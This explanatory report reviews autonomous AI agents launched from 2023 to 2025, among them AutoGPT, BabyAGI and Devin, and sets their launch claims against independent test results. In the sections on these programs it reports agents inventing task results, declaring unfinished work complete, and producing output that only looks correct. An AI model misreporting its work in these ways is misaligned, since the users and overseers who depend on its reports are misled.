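# Autonomous AI agents that fell short of their launch promises, 2023 to 2025

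## What is an AI agent, and how can a launch promise be tested?

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop. The model chooses an action, receives the result, and repeats this until it signals that the goal has been reached. Between March 2023 and January 2025, programmers and companies launched a series of agents that they promised would carry out whole tasks alone, such as starting a business, repairing software, ordering groceries, or filling in web forms. Reviewers and researchers who tried them found that most failed at most of their tasks. Agents have become much more capable since then. The early failures may have exposed a lasting weakness on long tasks, or they may have reflected an early stage of a fast-improving technology.

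### From language model to agent

Engineers build a language model by training a program on very large amounts of text until it can predict what comes next. Given a passage, the model produces a likely continuation, one small piece at a time, and further training teaches it to continue a question with a useful answer. Some models also accept images, but they still output text. GPT-4, the OpenAI model behind the first agents of 2023, could write an email but could not send it on its own. Patterns.dev's *AI Field Guide* distinguishes the model, which receives context and returns text, from the agent, which is the whole system around the model and can use tools, keep track of progress and stop.

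The software around the model is the scaffold, which some engineers call a harness. It gives the model tools, memory and the loop in which it acts. Suppose a hotel guest asks an agent to move a booking by one day. The scaffold sends the model this request and a list of tools, such as one that looks up bookings and one that changes them. The model replies with a short text in an agreed format that names the look-up tool and the booking number. The scaffold recognises the format, runs the look-up, adds the result to the conversation and sends the whole conversation back to the model. The model then uses the booking's details to pick the next action, which might be asking the guest a question or changing the booking. The loop ends when the model writes that the task is complete, or when the scaffold reaches a limit such as a maximum number of steps.

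A computer-use agent follows the same cycle but uses a screen instead of a list of special tools. In OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the scaffold adds a screenshot to the model's context, and the model reasons in text about its next step, then clicks, scrolls or types. This repeats until the model decides that the task is complete or that it needs the user.

These systems are agents because the model decides which steps to take. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* contrasts them with workflows, in which a programmer fixes the sequence of steps and the model only carries out each one. An agent can therefore take on jobs whose steps nobody can list beforehand, but it costs more to run and its early errors can compound. The scaffold may affect the outcome as much as the model does. When Anthropic's engineers built a coding agent, the model kept making mistakes with file locations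 after it had moved to another folder. They changed the tool to accept only full file paths, and the same model stopped making those mistakes. A task may therefore fail because of the model, the scaffold, or a poor fit between them.

Everything the model works from during a task, including the goal, the tool descriptions and the record of earlier steps, must fit into its context window, the amount of text it can take in at one time. Every turn of the loop lengthens the record. Once the record outgrows the window, the scaffold has to drop parts of it, summarise them, or store them elsewhere and retrieve them when they seem relevant. Latent Space's *The Anatomy of Autonomy*, an essay from the spring of 2023, linked the rise of several database start-ups to this limit.

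The word "agent" had no settled meaning for most of this period. The programmer Simon Willison once gathered 211 definitions from Twitter users. In September 2025, Willison (2025), in *I think “agent” may finally have a widely enough agreed upon definition*, settled on "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal", where LLM stands for large language model. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had offered a different definition in a launch video that January, which Willison (2025) transcribed in *Introducing Operator*: "You give them a task and they go off and do it." Altman's definition includes success at the task, so a program that runs tools in a loop but fails every job is an agent only by Willison's. Willison's definition is better for testing promises because it leaves open whether the agent succeeds.

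### The launches

The open-source programs came first. Toran Bruce Richards, a developer in Edinburgh, published AutoGPT (at first written Auto-GPT) on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023 (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*). Yohei Nakajima, a venture investor in Seattle, released the much smaller BabyAGI on 2 April, according to Latent Space. On 9 November 2023 Humane announced the Ai Pin, a screenless device worn on clothing, at $699 plus $24 a month (Humane, 2023). On 9 January 2024 rabbit announced the R1, a $199 handheld device meant to operate apps for its owner (rabbit, 2024, *introducing r1, a pocket companion that moves AI from words to action*). The start-up Cognition presented Devin, a coding agent, on 12 March 2024 (Wu, 2024, *Introducing Devin, the first AI software engineer*). On 22 October 2024 Anthropic gave developers access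 to the first computer-use agent from a leading laboratory (Anthropic, 2024, *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku*). OpenAI released Operator, an agent that works in its own web browser, on 23 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025, *Introducing Operator*).

### Who promised what, and for when

A company is answerable for its claims in a way that a hobbyist is not, because it uses them to sell a product. rabbit wrote that the R1's operating system could handle "most of one's digital errands", and took orders the same day. Wu wrote that Devin could plan and carry out engineering tasks "requiring thousands of decisions", and invited readers to hire it.

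Richards gave AutoGPT away for free, and users paid only OpenAI for the use of its model. The program's early documentation, *Auto-GPT*, opened with the claim that it "autonomously develops and manages businesses to increase net worth". Further down, the same page described the program as "Not a polished application or product, just an experiment", warned that it might not perform well in complex business settings, and asked anyone who saw it succeed there to share the results. An AutoGPT run that fails to build a business therefore contradicts the opening claim but is consistent with the warning. Nakajima promised even less. According to Kahn, Nakajima was new to GitHub, was surprised that other developers ran the code, and had published a version that did not execute its own answers.

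Much of what the public heard in 2023 came from commentators rather than from either program's author. Kahn told readers of *Fortune* that they could use BabyAGI to plan and automatically run a campaign for more Twitter followers, or a content marketing business. Only later in the article did he mention that the original could not act and that other developers had since added this ability. Latent Space called autonomous agents the "fifth killer app" of the new AI, but also judged that AutoGPT's fully automatic mode was very likely to go wrong and compared agents in 2023 with self-driving cars in about 2015. People on Twitter tended to leave out such caveats. A reviewer at Tom's Hardware found many developers there boasting of uses that AutoGPT could not accomplish, or that were too vague to be useful. Commentators' failed claims are evidence of hype around a program, but only weak evidence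 that its author misled anyone.

Promises also differ in when they are due. In its launch text, rabbit wrote that the R1's system would know how to work the most popular apps "at launch" and that owners would be able to teach it new ones "in the near future". A reviewer could check the first claim on the day the device arrived, but the absence of the teaching feature in the first weeks broke no promise. Humane wrote that the Ai Pin's possibilities would grow with future updates, which no one could test because it gave neither a date nor a specific result.

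Finally, some companies labeled their releases as early versions. Anthropic called computer use a public beta, "at times cumbersome and error-prone", and advised developers to begin with low-risk tasks. OpenAI called Operator a research preview and named slideshows and calendars among the things it handled badly. Cognition offered "early access" to Devin through a waitlist, but it attributed this to limited capacity, and its post listed no weaknesses. The Ai Pin and the R1 went on sale as finished consumer goods. An early-version label lowers the reliability that a fair reader should expect, but the company is still responsible for the other claims on the page. OpenAI also told Operator's users, who paid for its most expensive individual subscription, that they only had to describe a task and Operator could "handle the rest".

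### Success rate and reliability

An agent's success rate is the share of attempted tasks that end in an acceptable result. Someone has to decide what is acceptable, and the agent's own closing message is unreliable evidence, since an agent may change the wrong record and still report success. In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) gave agents 507 simulated business tasks, such as refunds, booking changes and insurance claims, and inspected the databases afterwards. They counted a success only when every required change was present and there were no unwanted ones.

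In this report, reliability means how consistently an agent succeeds over repeated attempts at tasks of a given kind. Two agents with the same success rate can differ in reliability. One might always complete the same half of its tasks and fail the rest, while the other completes any task half of the time, at random. An office could give the first agent only the work it can do, but somebody would have to check every result from the second. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), proposes a score for this consistency. If an agent succeeds at a task with frequency *p*, its consistency on that task is (2*p* − 1)², which is 1 when the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 when it succeeds half of the time. Because an agent that never succeeds gets a perfect score, the score is useful only alongside the success rate. The paper uses "reliability"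 more broadly, to also cover how well an agent copes with small changes in its conditions, whether its stated confidence matches its results, and how much damage its failures do.

*On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses repeated trials to sort tasks into those an agent solves in every run, those it solves in some runs, and those it never solves. Li and colleagues ran each task 20 times. Qwen3.8-27B, a small open model, solved about 11% of the tasks every time, 78% sometimes, and 11% never, with an average success rate of 51.7%. Claude Opus 5, the strongest model they tested, averaged 66.5% and solved 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 runs. A customer told only that the Qwen model had solved 89% of the tasks at least once would greatly overestimate its reliability.

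### Why a demonstration shows so little

A launch video shows at least one success, but how surprising that success is depends on how many attempts were made. If an agent succeeds 15% of the time and its attempts are independent, the chance that it fails 20 times in a row is 0.85²⁰, or about 4%. It therefore has about a 96% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 20 | Success in all 20 |
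|---|---|---|
| 5% | 64% | almost 0% |
| 15% | 96% | almost 0% |
| 50% | over 99.99% | 0.0001% |
| 90% | over 99.99% | 12% |
| 99% | over 99.99% | 82% |

As the middle column shows, if the maker could try 20 times, the 15% agent had a 96% chance of producing at least one success to film, and the 90% agent was practically certain to. A film of one success should therefore hardly change a viewer's opinion about which agent is on sale. If the maker had committed in advance to making a single attempt and showing the result, a success would have been six times as likely from the better agent, and the film would have been real evidence. Launch videos rarely state the number of attempts. The 15% figure is a fair one to use, because Wu gave Devin's success rate on a benchmark of real software faults as 13.86%, in the same post that showed it finishing one job after another.

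Some tasks are much harder than others, so real attempts are not independent draws at a fixed rate. An agent may fail a hard task 20 times running, but its maker can choose the task, which makes a successful demonstration easier to film. If an agent always succeeds at three tasks out of 20 and always fails the other 17, its success rate is again 15%, and anyone who tries all 20 will get three flawless demonstrations. The tasks chosen may also have little value. Axios' *OpenAI's Operator agent clicks, types and buys for you* (2025), a report on Operator's launch, observed that all the demonstrations involved things people could already do easily without an agent.

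A maker can also choose how to word the request in a demonstration. OpenAI, unusually, published a table of successes and attempts alongside its demonstrations. Asked to find a London concert hall with certain features, the agent succeeded 8 times out of 10 when the request included hints about how to use the website, and 3 times out of 10 without them. A film of the version with hints would be honest but would still mislead a user who did not know which hints to give. Such a table is far better evidence than a film, but ten attempts are few. Even ten successes out of ten would be compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with a true success rate as low as 69%.

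A demonstration shows that an agent can complete a task at least once. This is very useful when failures do little harm and are easy to recognise, as with code that can be checked with tests, because the user can try again. It is much less useful for issuing a refund, sending an email or making a purchase, where failed attempts have consequences.

### The three-part test

To judge a launch promise, we need to know what the makers or promoters promised, what independent users measured at launch, and what the product or its successors do now.

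A test of a launch promise should record the promise's original wording, date and speaker, along with any label or stated limit. Without these details, a reviewer could easily blame a programmer for a commentator's enthusiasm, or let a company recast a claim about the shipped product as a future plan.

Measurements at launch should come from people who had no stake in the product, chose the tasks themselves and reported failures as well as successes. Few early reviews fully meet this standard. Many covered only a handful of tasks, once each, which gives a rough success rate but almost no information about reliability. The date of a review also matters, because the products kept changing. Jesse Lyu, the founder of rabbit, told Fortune (2024) that by November 2024 the company had issued more than 20 software updates and the R1 could work with any website, compared with four services at launch.

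Testing an agent's current performance helps show whether its early failures reflected a lasting weakness. If the original product is no longer available, its successors have to be tested instead. In July 2025, for example, OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT as ChatGPT agent and announced that the separate Operator site would close. If the successors reliably do what the original could not, the promise was premature, but it was still false for the people who paid for the product at launch.

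## Why did AutoGPT and BabyAGI rarely finish their tasks?

AutoGPT and BabyAGI ran a loop much like the one agents still use, and within weeks of their release users complained that it kept repeating the same steps without making progress. The programs may have failed because of the loop's design, the models inside it, or the small amount of text those models could take in.

### Claims and attention

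Richards announced AutoGPT on Twitter as an experiment to make GPT-4 "into a fully autonomous AI", and told readers they could give it "whatever task you like". DirectIndustry (2023), which reproduced the post, also reported Richards's view that human supervision should remain essential. The program's first documentation promised that it would run businesses, and a later version of *Auto-GPT*, from after mid-April, made the broader promise to "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Richards also tweeted that the program could save humanity from mass job loss by giving everyone a team of agents, according to ETCentric's *Auto-GPT Generates Social Sizzle, Ushers in Era of AI Agents*.

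Nakajima first hoped to automate a whole start-up with GPT-4, but told Kahn he later realised his prototype would work better as an agent for single tasks. A friend coined the name BabyAGI, after artificial general intelligence, a hypothetical AI with the full range of human abilities. According to its documentation, Nakajima did not mean to imply that the program was such an AI.

GitHub users can star a project, which works like bookmarking it. AutoGPT collected 44,000 stars in seven days, according to *Auto-GPT Unmasked* (Xiao, 2023), which judged the program unsuitable for real-world use. Sequoia Capital's *Agents on the Brain* reports that AutoGPT passed 100,000 stars on 21 April, more than Kubernetes or Node.js, on which much of the internet's software runs. BabyAGI had 12,000. People can star a program with one click and without using it, so these numbers measure only curiosity.

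The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy added to the excitement by calling such programs the "next frontier of prompt engineering", as Latent Space reported. Sequoia Capital's *Exploring Autonomous Agents* described adding more commands, such as web searches, as an immediately achievable step towards making them useful. The investor Nathan Benaich was more cautious, telling Kahn that it remained to be seen "how robust they actually are".

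### How BabyAGI worked

BabyAGI had 105 lines of working code. The user supplied an objective and a first task. Suppose the objective was to find the cheapest way to send 40 boxes of books from Leeds to Lyon. The program then repeated four steps:

1. It took the first task from its list, for example "List carriers that ship from Leeds to Lyon".
2. It sent the objective and the task to an OpenAI model, together with the stored results of related tasks, and received a text in reply.
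3. It saved this text as the task's result in Pinecone, a vector database. Such a database represents each text as a long series of numbers, chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. A search returns the stored texts closest to the query.
4. It asked the model to propose new tasks, given the objective, the last task and its result, and the tasks still waiting. Another request put the whole list in order of priority.

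The model had no tools in the second step, so when given the task "Compare the carriers' prices", it could only write plausible prices, which the program saved as a result for later tasks to build on. The *BabyAGI User Guide* from LangChain, a popular toolkit for linking prompts together, described the program as able to "generate and pretend to execute tasks". According to LangChain's *BabyAGI*, the program produced a good list of tasks but no concrete results when LangChain's developers ran it without tools.

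### How AutoGPT worked

AutoGPT had tools from the start. At every step, its scaffold assembled a long prompt for GPT-4. *AutoGPT's Prompt* (2023) reproduces an example with three goals: increase net worth, grow a Twitter account, and develop and manage multiple businesses. The prompt next listed constraints. The model's short-term memory was limited to about 4,000 words, so it should save important information to files, and it could not get help from the user. The prompt then listed numbered commands for searching Google, reading a website, or starting a second copy of the model and giving it a task.

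The model had to answer in a fixed format with its thoughts, a plan, criticism of that plan, and one command. The scaffold waited for the user's approval before running the command, unless the user had turned on continuous mode. GPT-3.5, a weaker and cheaper model, summarised long files. The scaffold also kept a long-term memory and searched it for passages similar to the current text, much as BabyAGI searched Pinecone.

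### What fitted in the context window, and what it cost

Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. GPT-4's standard version had a context window of about 8,000 tokens. Suppose each step of a task adds 1,000 tokens to the record. The record fills the window at the eighth step, and from the ninth on, the scaffold has to leave something out. By step 50 the record is 50,000 tokens long, and at most 16% of it fits. In practice the window filled sooner, because it also had to hold the goals, the list of commands and the model's reply.

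OpenAI charged for every token sent, including those it had already received in earlier requests. If each request resends as much of the record as fits, the total input over 50 steps is

1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) + 42 × 8,000 = 36,000 + 336,000 = 372,000 tokens.

This comes to about $11 at the launch price of $0.03 per thousand input tokens, which Analytics India Magazine reported. Output cost $0.06 per thousand tokens, which would add about $1 if the model wrote 300 tokens per step. With a window large enough for the whole record, the same 50 steps would have used 1,275,000 input tokens and cost $38. The small window therefore reduced the bill only because it left most of the work out of the model's input.

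These sums fit what people reported. According to *Auto-GPT*, a full day of developing the program cost up to $20, and a disappointed user quoted by Analytics India Magazine said they had "wasted $10" trying it. Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, told Kahn that the most immediate risk of these programs was accidentally running up large charges.

### How the loop produced the reported failures

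A common complaint was that the agents repeated themselves. *On AutoGPT*, an essay from the time, passed on one user's advice to watch the program in case it was "caught in a loop". The problem was rooted in the program's design, although the essay called it easy to fix. Once the record of a failed search had dropped out of AutoGPT's context window, the model received the same goals and commands as before and was likely to choose the same search. Similarly, BabyAGI's prompt for new tasks listed the waiting tasks but not the finished ones, so the model could easily propose a finished task again.

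Users complained that AutoGPT lost focus. Its goals, such as "Increase net worth", stayed in the prompt at every step, but the record of which plan the model had chosen and why disappeared. By the fortieth step, little in the prompt directed the model to continue that plan instead of starting another. BabyAGI generated new tasks from the latest result, so a stray remark about customs forms could lead to three tasks about customs forms, each of which could produce more.

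Invented results were worst in BabyAGI, for the reason given above, but vector search could spread them in either program. Vector search retrieves text that resembles the current task, whether or not the text is true, so a request for prices could easily retrieve a made-up price list.

Neither program could reliably detect when it had finished. BabyAGI's documentation described its cycle as an "infinite loop", and no step checked whether the objective had been reached. According to Taskade, a company that sells its own agents, Nakajima added the ability to stop in late April, in a more powerful version called BabyBeeAGI. AutoGPT relied on the model to judge when the task was done, and its documentation warned that continuous mode might "run forever".

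Most of this evidence is anecdotal. Users posted single runs, often without stating the goal or the model, and nobody knows how many runs went unreported. Gizmodo's *BabyAGI is the little infant that could* found that BabyAGI had little capacity for specific tasks beyond making lists, but mentioned users who had got it to write and test working code with a lot of human help. BabyAGI's default model was GPT-3.5, so some of the poor results may reflect a cheaper model than the one named in the headlines.

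### Two controlled tests

In *Auto-GPT for Online Decision Making* (June 2023), Yang, Yue and He ran four models in the same AutoGPT-style loop. One test was WebShop, a simulated store with more than a million Amazon products, where the agent succeeds only if it buys an item that matches every part of the request, including options and price. The other was ALFWorld, a set of text games with household tasks such as heating a mug and putting it on the countertop.

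| Model in the loop | WebShop (50 tasks) | ALFWorld (134 games) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 24% | 48.5% |
| Claude | 14% | 8.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 12% | 7.5% |
| Vicuna | 0% | 0% |

GPT-4 made 12 purchases on WebShop and GPT-3.5 made 6, a difference that could be luck. The difference on ALFWorld, 65 games to 10, is too large to be luck. Vicuna, a small open model, failed every shopping task because it could not write replies in the required format, so the loop never started.

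The ALFWorld results also relate to the problem of knowing when to stop. With GPT-3.5, the agent had a completion rate of 87% but a precision of only 8%, which appears to mean that it declared most games finished and was wrong about more than nine in ten of them. With GPT-4, the completion rate was 58% and the precision was 63%. Stopping too early is as much a failure as never stopping, but the user may not notice that the task is unfinished.

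These conditions were easier than those of the public program. Yang and colleagues gave the models only a few possible actions, and included one to three examples of how to use them because results without examples were poor.

The second test used AutoGPT itself. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, November 2023) presented 466 questions that are tedious but conceptually simple for people. One asks for the number of patients enrolled in an acne trial, listed on a US government website. Level 1 questions take up to about five steps, Level 2 questions between five and ten, and Level 3 questions any number. One of the paper's six authors was affiliated with AutoGPT, so the test is unlikely to have been biased against it.

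| | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Average time, Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 9.1% | 2.6% | 0% | 0.2 minutes |
| AutoGPT with GPT-4 | 14.4% | 0.4% | 0% | 7.6 minutes |
| GPT-4 with tools picked by a person | 30.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 0.65 minutes |
| People | 93.9% | 91.8% | 87.3% | 6.8 minutes |

AutoGPT's percentages correspond to about 22 correct answers out of 466, or 5%. On Level 1, it took slightly longer than a person and was usually wrong. On Level 2, GPT-4 did better on its own, without web access, than it did with AutoGPT. Mialon and colleagues suspected that the prompt and settings AutoGPT used to call the model were responsible, and said that new tests were needed. AutoGPT's scaffold was clearly part of the problem, since the same model answered far more questions when a person chose its tools. But even with a person choosing the tools, GPT-4 missed nine in ten of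 the Level 2 questions.

GPT-4 also failed most tasks when used with other scaffolds. On WebArena, a benchmark of tasks on realistic copies of websites, an agent using the June 2023 version of GPT-4 completed 14.9% of the tasks, according to a leaderboard reproduced in *ST-WebAgentBench* (2024).

### Was the loop at fault, or the model?

In 2025 the journalist Timothy B. Lee argued in *How a big shift in training LLMs led to a capability explosion* that the loop was sound but the models had not been trained for multi-step work. Developers had trained GPT-4 mostly to predict text and to give good single replies. Later they used much more reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task, a program or another model scores the outcome, and training makes successful sequences of actions more likely. This gives the model practice at recovering from a failed search, which finished texts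 rarely show.

Few people outside the AI labs could act on this in 2023. *Thoughts on LLM Agents* points out that a programmer with only an OpenAI key could not change the model and had to innovate in the software around it. This helps explain why so many remedies of the time added commands, memory or agents.

If Lee is right, newer models should succeed in much the same loop. Today's agents keep most of AutoGPT's design, including the reply in a fixed format that names a tool. Fewer agents now use separate requests to create and rank tasks, as BabyAGI did, because newer models can plan as they go.

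Agents using this loop now perform far better. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) reports tests of two general-purpose scaffolds on 165 of the GAIA questions. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 had the best result, 64.8%, compared with AutoGPT's 5% on the full set. GPT-4.1 scored about the same in both scaffolds (49.7% and 50.3%), but replacing it with Claude Opus 4 in the first added 15 percentage points. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached 64.2% for about $0.74 per question. The answers to these 165 questions had been public since 2023, so some may have entered the newer models' training data and inflated their scores, though this is unlikely to account for most of a thirteenfold rise.

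The tests show that the model matters more than the scaffold, but they do not isolate the effect of training for multi-step work. GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by a wide margin in the same loop before such training was common, so general ability also matters. Context windows have grown too, which alone removes one cause of repetition. A record of 50,000 tokens, most of which did not fit in GPT-4's window, fits easily into the 200,000-token windows of many 2025 models.

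The best direct evidence for Lee's explanation comes from the 2023 experiment by Yang and colleagues. They also tested much smaller models that other researchers had trained on demonstrations of the same tasks. These models scored 22.7% on WebShop, about the same as GPT-4, and 30.6% on ALFWorld, nearly four times the score of GPT-3.5 or Claude. Training on the tasks made up for a large gap in general ability, although a model trained to shop in one simulated store cannot do much else.

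More turns of the loop do not seem to make up for a weaker model. *Exploring Autonomous Agents* (2025) tested scaffolds with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and the two best completed about half of their tasks. In TaskWeaver, one of those two, success rose quickly between the third and tenth turns, but further turns added less and less.

By the end of 2025, a company could build a competitive agent without training a model. *AgentIF-OneDay* (2026) compared four commercial agents on everyday tasks and scored Genspark, which the paper groups with products built on other companies' models, at 0.635. ChatGPT agent, which OpenAI trained with reinforcement learning, scored 0.626. Like Richards in 2023, Genspark's builders could not change the model they used, but the models available to them were far better at this kind of work.

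Lee is mostly right about the loop but understates AutoGPT's flaws. The basic cycle of acting and reading the result has lasted, but AutoGPT's version wasted some of GPT-4's ability. Both AutoGPT and BabyAGI also depended on a crude memory search to make up for a context window that was too small.

### What became of the two programs

Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024 and reused the name for a different project, according to Ecosyste.ms. The new BabyAGI is an experimental framework that stores small pieces of code in a database and combines them into agents. Nakajima still works as an investor, and told Every in *Building AI That Builds Itself* that coding was an "incredibly fun hobby".

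Richards's company replaced the AutoGPT script with the AutoGPT Platform, on which users build their own agents. In *What is AutoGPT?*, Belcic describes it as a way to automate multistep projects and complex workflows, a more modest offer than achieving any goal a user sets. The project had about 185,000 GitHub stars in June 2026, according to Brevis Research. It gained more than half of them in its first month.

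## Was Devin the AI software engineer it was launched as?

Cognition sold Devin for one occupation, software engineering. This work suits agents because they can run their own code and read the error messages. Three winners of programming contests had founded the company in November 2023, four months before the launch. Like AutoGPT, Devin worked in a loop, but it had its own computer with a command line, a code editor and a web browser. Customers described a job in Slack, a workplace chat program, much as they would to a colleague, and could then watch the work and answer Devin's questions.

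### The claims of March 2024

In his launch post of 12 March 2024, Wu called Devin "the first AI software engineer" and a "tireless, skilled teammate". He said it could plan and carry out tasks that required thousands of decisions, learn unfamiliar technologies, build and deploy apps from start to finish, find and fix bugs on its own, and train AI models. In another announcement, which The Pragmatic Engineer's *Is the “AI developer” a threat to jobs* quotes, Cognition said that Devin had passed hands-on job interviews set by leading AI companies and had "even completed real jobs on Upwork", a site where clients hire freelancers.

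Readers could judge Devin by its job title, since employers expect a software engineer to finish most ordinary jobs and to report back when a job turns out to be impossible. Wu gave one figure for comparison, Devin's score of 13.86% on SWE-bench.

Researchers built SWE-bench from GitHub issues, which are users' bug reports and feature requests. For each issue, the agent receives the report and the project's code from before the issue was resolved, and has to change the code. The grader then runs tests the agent has not seen. Some failed before the project's own programmers resolved the issue and passed afterwards, while others check that the rest of the program still works. In one of Wu's examples, Devin corrected how SymPy, an algebra program, handled logarithms. Passing the tests does not prove that the project's maintainers would want the code.

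Cognition tested Devin on a random quarter of the benchmark's 2,294 issues. Devin resolved about 79 of those issues, or 13.86%, and failed on about 490. The previous best result was 1.96% for a model that, like Devin, wasn't told which files to edit, and 4.80% for one that was. The sevenfold improvement over the unassisted result was remarkable research, but programmers had resolved every one of these issues before they entered the benchmark, so Devin still fell far short of human software engineers.

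Cognition deserves credit for publishing the share of real GitHub issues that Devin resolved, 13.9%. Anyone could have compared that figure with the title "AI software engineer", but few did. Contrary Research, which profiles start-ups for investors, cited the figure in the same sentence in which it said that Devin executes entire software projects.

### The Upwork video

The most criticized claim came with a video in which Devin took on an Upwork job. In April 2024 Carl Brown, a software engineer who runs the YouTube channel Internet of Bugs, compared the video with the original advertisement and code. The client had asked for "detailed instructions" on how to run a set of published computer vision models on a server rented from Amazon. According to 80 Level's *"First AI Software Engineer" Creators Are Accused of Lying*, Cognition gave Devin only the first sentence of the advertisement,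 which did not mention the instructions, and told it to "figure it out". Devin ran the models itself and wrote a report on the results instead of the instructions the client had requested.

As 80 Level explained, Devin was also fixing its own mistake when the video appeared to show it finding and repairing an error in the published code. Devin had created the faulty file, which was not in that code. Brown said that reproducing Devin's result took only a suitable server and "two commands with the right paths", Analytics India Magazine reported. Palazzolo, in The Information's *When Does ‘Fake It Till You Make It’ Just Become ‘Faking It’?*, also relayed Brown's point that Devin seemed to take more than six hours on a task that should have taken half an hour.

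The complaint about speed is the weakest of these. A slow agent can still be useful if it is cheap and needs no attention, and Brown had a head start from watching the video. The mismatch with the advertisement matters more, though Cognition's prompt was at fault, not Devin. Cognition's worst mistake was telling viewers that they could watch Devin get paid for doing work. Tangermann's *The “First AI Software Engineer” Is Bungling the Vast Majority of Tasks* quotes Brown calling this claim "just a lie". Brown also found what Devin had actually done "kind of impressive". Neither 80 Level nor Tangermann quotes a reply from Cognition.

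Even a faultless video would have shown only that Devin could finish one job Cognition had chosen. For most of 2024, outsiders could not easily learn more because developers still had to apply for access, as Analytics India Magazine complained late in the year. Investors did not wait for wider testing. Less than three weeks after the launch, Mollman (2024) reported on the company's plans in *AI startup Cognition Labs, founded in November, seeks $2 billion valuation*. Cognition reached that valuation in April, when investors put in $176 million, according to Forbes' *Codebreakers* (2024).

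### A month of testing at Answer.AI

Cognition opened Devin to many more customers in December 2024, starting at $500 a month for engineering teams. In January 2025, the research lab Answer.AI published the most detailed independent test, *Thoughts On A Month With Devin*. It lists 20 tasks from the lab's own work that staff had given Devin, with the result of each.

| Kind of task | Tasks | Successes | Inconclusive | Failures |
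|---|---|---|---|---|
| Creating a new project | 8 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Research | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Analysing existing code | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Changing an existing project | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| All | 20 | 3 | 3 | 14 |

The first task went very well. A tester asked Devin to copy data from Notion, a note-taking service, into a Google spreadsheet. Devin read the documentation of both services and guided the tester through Google's menus for issuing access credentials. The job took about an hour, but only a few minutes of the tester's attention. Another tester, working entirely from a phone, got Devin to build a program that tracked the historical positions of Jupiter and Saturn. In the third success, Devin researched how to build a chatbot that summarises each day's messages. The accompanying code was not entirely correct, but the tester had only wanted a general idea.

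Several failures resembled those of AutoGPT. When asked to collect an author's 25 most recent papers from Google Scholar, Devin got stuck trying again and again to extract them from the web page. In other cases, it wrote far too much code. One tester, who wanted to connect a note-taking app to a writing tool, found reading Devin's code more confusing than writing it from scratch would have been.

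One failure was harder to deal with because it looked like a success. Devin made a sample colour theme for web pages, and the result looked good until the tester tried to modify it and found that the theme did nothing. The page was showing the default colours, and a user who only glanced at it would have accepted the work.

The best-known case involved Railway, a service that hosts applications on the internet. A tester asked Devin to put several applications into a single Railway deployment so that they could share one database. Railway does not allow this. Devin spent more than a day trying different approaches and invented Railway features. Answer.AI counted the result as inconclusive because the request was impossible, which is fair as a measure of coding ability. But a competent engineer would have found out that it was impossible and told the client, so the case counts heavily against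 calling Devin a software engineer.

Calling three of the results inconclusive was also generous to Devin. In one, it reviewed a program of fewer than 700 lines for security weaknesses and found some real ones, but also reported others that did not exist. In another, it investigated why a login method failed when a tester set up a server with a script. The script was not the cause, but Devin never suggested looking elsewhere.

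#### Why unpredictable success was worth so little

The testers could not predict which tasks Devin would complete. Tasks similar to its early successes failed, and the kind of task was a poor guide. All three successes were among the 11 new projects and research tasks rather than the nine tasks involving existing code, but this may be luck, since randomly distributed successes would all fall in the first group about 14% of the time.

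This uncertainty removed most of the benefit. Suppose a job takes a programmer 90 minutes. If Devin succeeds 15% of the time and nobody can tell in advance when, handing over the job saves

0.15 × 90 = 13.5 minutes

on average. The programmer gains only by spending less than that on explaining the job, answering questions and checking the result. A programmer who could recognise the suitable jobs beforehand would hand over only those, and save most of the 90 minutes each time.

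The testers spent much longer than 13.5 minutes. One wanted a feature that would show a warning if what a user typed differed from values in a database. After several hours working through Devin's attempts, the tester gave up on Devin and wrote the feature in about 90 minutes. Johno Whitaker, one of the team, concluded that Devin could do only tasks so small and well defined that "I may as well do them myself".

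### Ten tasks at Liquid AI

An engineer at Liquid AI, which develops language models, had reached a similar result a few weeks earlier. *Testing Devin* (2024), published on 25 December, describes ten tasks the engineer gave Devin on the company's chat application, ranging from small visual changes to deployment improvements. Devin completed one task, partly completed another, and failed the other eight even after rounds of corrections. The engineer spent $212 in usage credits, about $21 per task.

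Devin fully succeeded only at the simplest task, building a stand-in for the application's database that programmers could use in tests. In the partial success, Devin wrote an acceptable draft, but the engineer then thought of a better design, found it too much trouble to explain, and finished the work alone. Devin's later steps sometimes undid its earlier ones, which the engineer attributed to limited context length, a problem AutoGPT had also had.

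The engineer judged Devin's code to be about as good as Claude's, but found Devin "way worse than me + Claude" at getting work done. Answer.AI's team also worked better with Cursor than with Devin, because Cursor, a code editor with a built-in language model, let them correct the model after each small step. Both teams got better results from AI when a person stayed in charge. By late 2024 the models could write useful code, but Devin lacked the judgement to work for hours without correction, which was the ability that was supposed to set it apart from cheaper products.

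### How far the two tests can be trusted

Neither team sold a rival coding agent, and both reported successes along with failures. But together they tested Devin on only 30 tasks, and it succeeded at four, or 13%. Even if the tasks were a random sample of programmers' work, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 31%. Counting every inconclusive or partial result as a success raises the total to eight of 30.

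The testers also chose the tasks themselves, and their choices may have put Devin at a disadvantage. At least six of its 14 failures in Answer.AI's test involved nbdev or FastHTML, programming tools that Answer.AI's staff rely on but few other companies use. Language models are trained on fewer examples of such tools than of popular ones. But the testers gave Devin plenty of documentation and examples, and Wu had promised that it could learn unfamiliar technologies, which customers with unusual software were entitled to believe.

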